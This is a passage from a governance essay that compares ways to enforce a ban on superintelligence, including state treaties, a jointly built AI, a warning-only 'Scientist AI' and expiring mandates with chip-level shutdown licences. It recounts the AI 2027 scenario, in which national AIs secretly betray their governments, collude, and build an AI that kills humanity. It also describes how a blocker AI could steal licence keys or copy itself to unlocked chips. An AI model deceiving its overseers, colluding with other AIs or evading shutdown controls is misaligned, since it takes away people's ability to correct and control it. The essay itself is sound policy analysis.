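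Sharing the work among institutions can also make a ban more or less reliable, depending on how they divide it. Suppose 20 countries have the chips and skills to build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 99% chance of enforcing the ban on its own territory. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 50 such countries, it falls to 61%. Overlapping responsibilities make the ban more reliable. If two institutions each have an independent 90% chance of noticing the same project, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. A pivotal process would therefore need several institutions watching each place, and governments would have to let foreigners watch them.

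### An AI that rivals build together

Two rivals that distrust each other's AI might agree on a joint one. Each would inspect the design, so neither would have to rely on the other's promises. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes such a system in detail. It is fiction written as a forecast, so it provides no evidence that events would go this way, but it is a useful example of how the checks could fail.

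The scenario "AI 2027" has two endings, and in both of them the United States and China create an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce a peace treaty. By then, each country depends on an AI far more capable than its officials, and these two AIs negotiate the terms and design Consensus-1 together. Factories in both countries make chips that will run only AI that complies with the treaty, and these gradually replace the old chips worldwide. Once the old chips are gone, nobody has the hardware to run a competing AI.

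People on each side can check much of this. They can examine the new chips for signs of tampering, count the old ones and watch the other side destroy them. But they don't understand Consensus-1's design well enough to check its goals themselves, so they have to ask their own AI.

In the darker ending, both of those AIs are secretly disloyal. Rather than fight each other on behalf of their makers, they use the treaty to settle their own dispute over resources. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between their aims, with no regard for human aims. People celebrate the end of the arms race, and Consensus-1 later kills them. In the other ending, the American AI is loyal, but the Chinese AI betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space. This leaves the small American committee in charge of the loyal AI in a commanding position.

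A real joint project could have the same weakness as the one in the story. American inspectors would look mainly for anything that favoured China, and Chinese inspectors for anything that favoured the United States, so a system that favoured neither country but had aims of its own could satisfy both. A second team would add less protection if both teams relied on similar AI, because they would probably miss the same flaws.

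Even a perfectly honest Consensus-1 would concentrate power. Once the old chips were gone, no government could resist it, and the two rival countries would have created a permanent blocker with very wide powers. They could reduce this risk by keeping some independent AI and giving each country its own way to shut the joint system down. But either country could then end the ban whenever it liked, so the arrangement would be about as strong as an ordinary treaty.

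### AI that only detects and warns

If the danger comes from AI that acts, people could use AI to find forbidden projects and handle enforcement themselves. The best-known design for an AI that doesn't act is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both estimate how uncertain their outputs are. The system is meant to have no goals of its own and to explain the world without trying to please people or change anything.

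Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail on other AI. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would stop the action if the estimate was too high. That could keep an agent under control, but only if its owners had installed the guardrail, and a secret project would leave it out.

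A Scientist AI could help detect secret projects by estimating how likely a building is to hold undeclared chips, given its power use, deliveries and staff. Its design removes goals but keeps intelligence, so it might be very good at this, unlike the "weak" AI that Yudkowsky considers useless for blocking superintelligence. It could also be intelligent enough to fall under a ban itself. The American bill covers AI that surpasses people in most fields, so it might forbid a good enough Scientist AI. ControlAI's definition might not include it, because that definition depends on the ability to defeat or evade the authorities.

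Good advice wouldn't give governments the power to force others to comply. If a nuclear-armed state refused to close a laboratory, other governments would know where the laboratory was but would have the same unpleasant options as before. Advice would help most under a treaty whose members were already strong enough to enforce it and mainly lacked information.

It is doubtful that they would act in time. In the earlier example of a million computing jobs a year, the AI raised about 1,000 false alarms for ten real ones. If inspectors examined every flagged job and judged 99% of them correctly, about ten real cases and ten false ones would remain, so each remaining warning would have about a 50% chance of being real. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise that to about 99%. But each check takes time and needs access that a hostile state would refuse. If a project was only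 days from success, leaders might have to choose between striking without enough evidence to justify it and waiting for more evidence while the project might succeed.

Agreeing on responses beforehand, such as an automatic inspection at one level of probability and sanctions at a higher one, could shorten the delay. The next step would be to let the AI trigger the response itself, which would make it more than an adviser.

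An AI adviser can have a lot of influence even if people always make the final decision. Officials who can't check its reasoning may get used to approving whatever it recommends, and whoever trained it could then steer them without giving an order. The people who choose its questions could also use it against their political opponents. Rival governments could each train their own version and compare the answers. That would reveal some errors and hidden loyalties, though probably not mistakes shared by all the versions.

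### Mandates that expire

End dates are the simplest protection against a blocker that stays in power too long, and lawmakers already use them for smaller powers. A proposed American programme for testing advanced AI would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. ControlAI's draft would let a minister who thinks an AI is becoming dangerous order a company to stop work for up to six months, even if the company has broken no law.

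The most important factor is who can renew the power. Congress would have to vote to continue the testing programme, but the British minister could personally renew the order any number of times, after reviewing it and giving Parliament the reasons. A minister who thought the order was necessary when it was made will probably still think so six months later.

A group of countries can also legally make a temporary arrangement permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, mentions that they extended it indefinitely in 1995. The extension was probably the right decision about nuclear weapons.

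If several independent bodies vote on each renewal of a blocking AI's mandate, the founders face a trade-off over how many votes to require. Suppose there are five bodies, and each has a 90% chance of voting for renewal when the AI is still needed and a 40% chance when it isn't. If they vote independently, the results are:

| Votes needed | Chance that a needed AI is renewed ten times running | Chance that an unneeded AI is renewed once | Bodies the operators must control to stay in power | Bodies an enemy must control to end the mandate |
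|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.5% | 1% | 5 | 1 |
| Four of five | 43% | 9% | 4 | 2 |
| Three of five | 92% | 32% | 3 | 3 |

Requiring unanimity almost guarantees that the mandate will end too soon. A simple majority makes that much less likely, but it also makes it far easier for operators to stay. Longer terms would give a needed mandate fewer chances to lapse by accident, but people would have to wait longer to remove a bad operator. The bodies also have to be independent, because five courts and committees whose members all owe their jobs to the same president would act more like one body than five.

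Somebody has to enforce a vote to end the mandate. If the operators ignore the vote, a court can declare their power illegal but may have no means of taking it away. Technology could help, because withholding permission is easier than seizing a machine. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AI chips that would perform only a licensed amount of computation and then stop until a "governor" gave new permission. If each licence covered only a small amount, the governor could turn an AI off by not renewing its licence.

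Founders could divide the governor's key among the five bodies, so that the AI would expire by default unless enough of them cooperated to keep it running. This is the best answer to the problem of enforcement, but it works only if the AI can't get around the lock on its chips. A blocker strong enough to break into foreign data centres might steal the keys, or copy itself to unlicensed chips seized from a forbidden project. Operators who controlled the chip factories could make new chips without the lock. The founders would therefore have to keep the factories, the keys and some armed forces out of the operators' control, and an AI that couldn't overcome those defences might not overcome a hostile state's either.

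If the ban ended when the AI's authority expired, every project it had held back could restart at once, and voters might keep a blocker they no longer trusted because they feared that even more. It would be safer for the treaty to stay in force after the AI's mandate lapsed, with inspectors taking over. Governments would then have to maintain enough inspectors and equipment to manage without the AI, which would be expensive and would seem wasteful while the AI was working well.

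### The five arrangements compared

These arrangements can be combined, though the table treats each separately. For example, a treaty could use AI that only advises and give it a mandate that several members had to renew.

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | How it could fail | Does power become concentrated anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty enforced by states | The leading member governments, probably the United States and China | A nuclear-armed state refuses to join, or the members stop believing in the danger | Partly. Two governments could dominate the rest, or hand enforcement to AI step by step. |
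| Pivotal process | Many states and companies, each with part of the system | One country leaves a gap, or an advanced AI hacks the network | Not if each country controls its own part. Yes, if one body can activate the whole system. |
| Joint AI built by rivals | The AI, within whatever limits its founders can still enforce | Both sides miss the same flaw, or the AIs that design it are disloyal | Yes, once nobody has the means to resist it. |
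| AI that only detects and warns | The officials who receive the warnings | People act too late, distrust a correct warning or lack the strength to act | Less than with the others, unless officials follow the AI automatically or let it trigger the response. |
| Expiring or shared mandate | The operators until expiry, and the bodies that vote on renewal | The mandate lapses too soon, or the operators ignore the vote | Yes, if the operators can keep the AI running without permission. |
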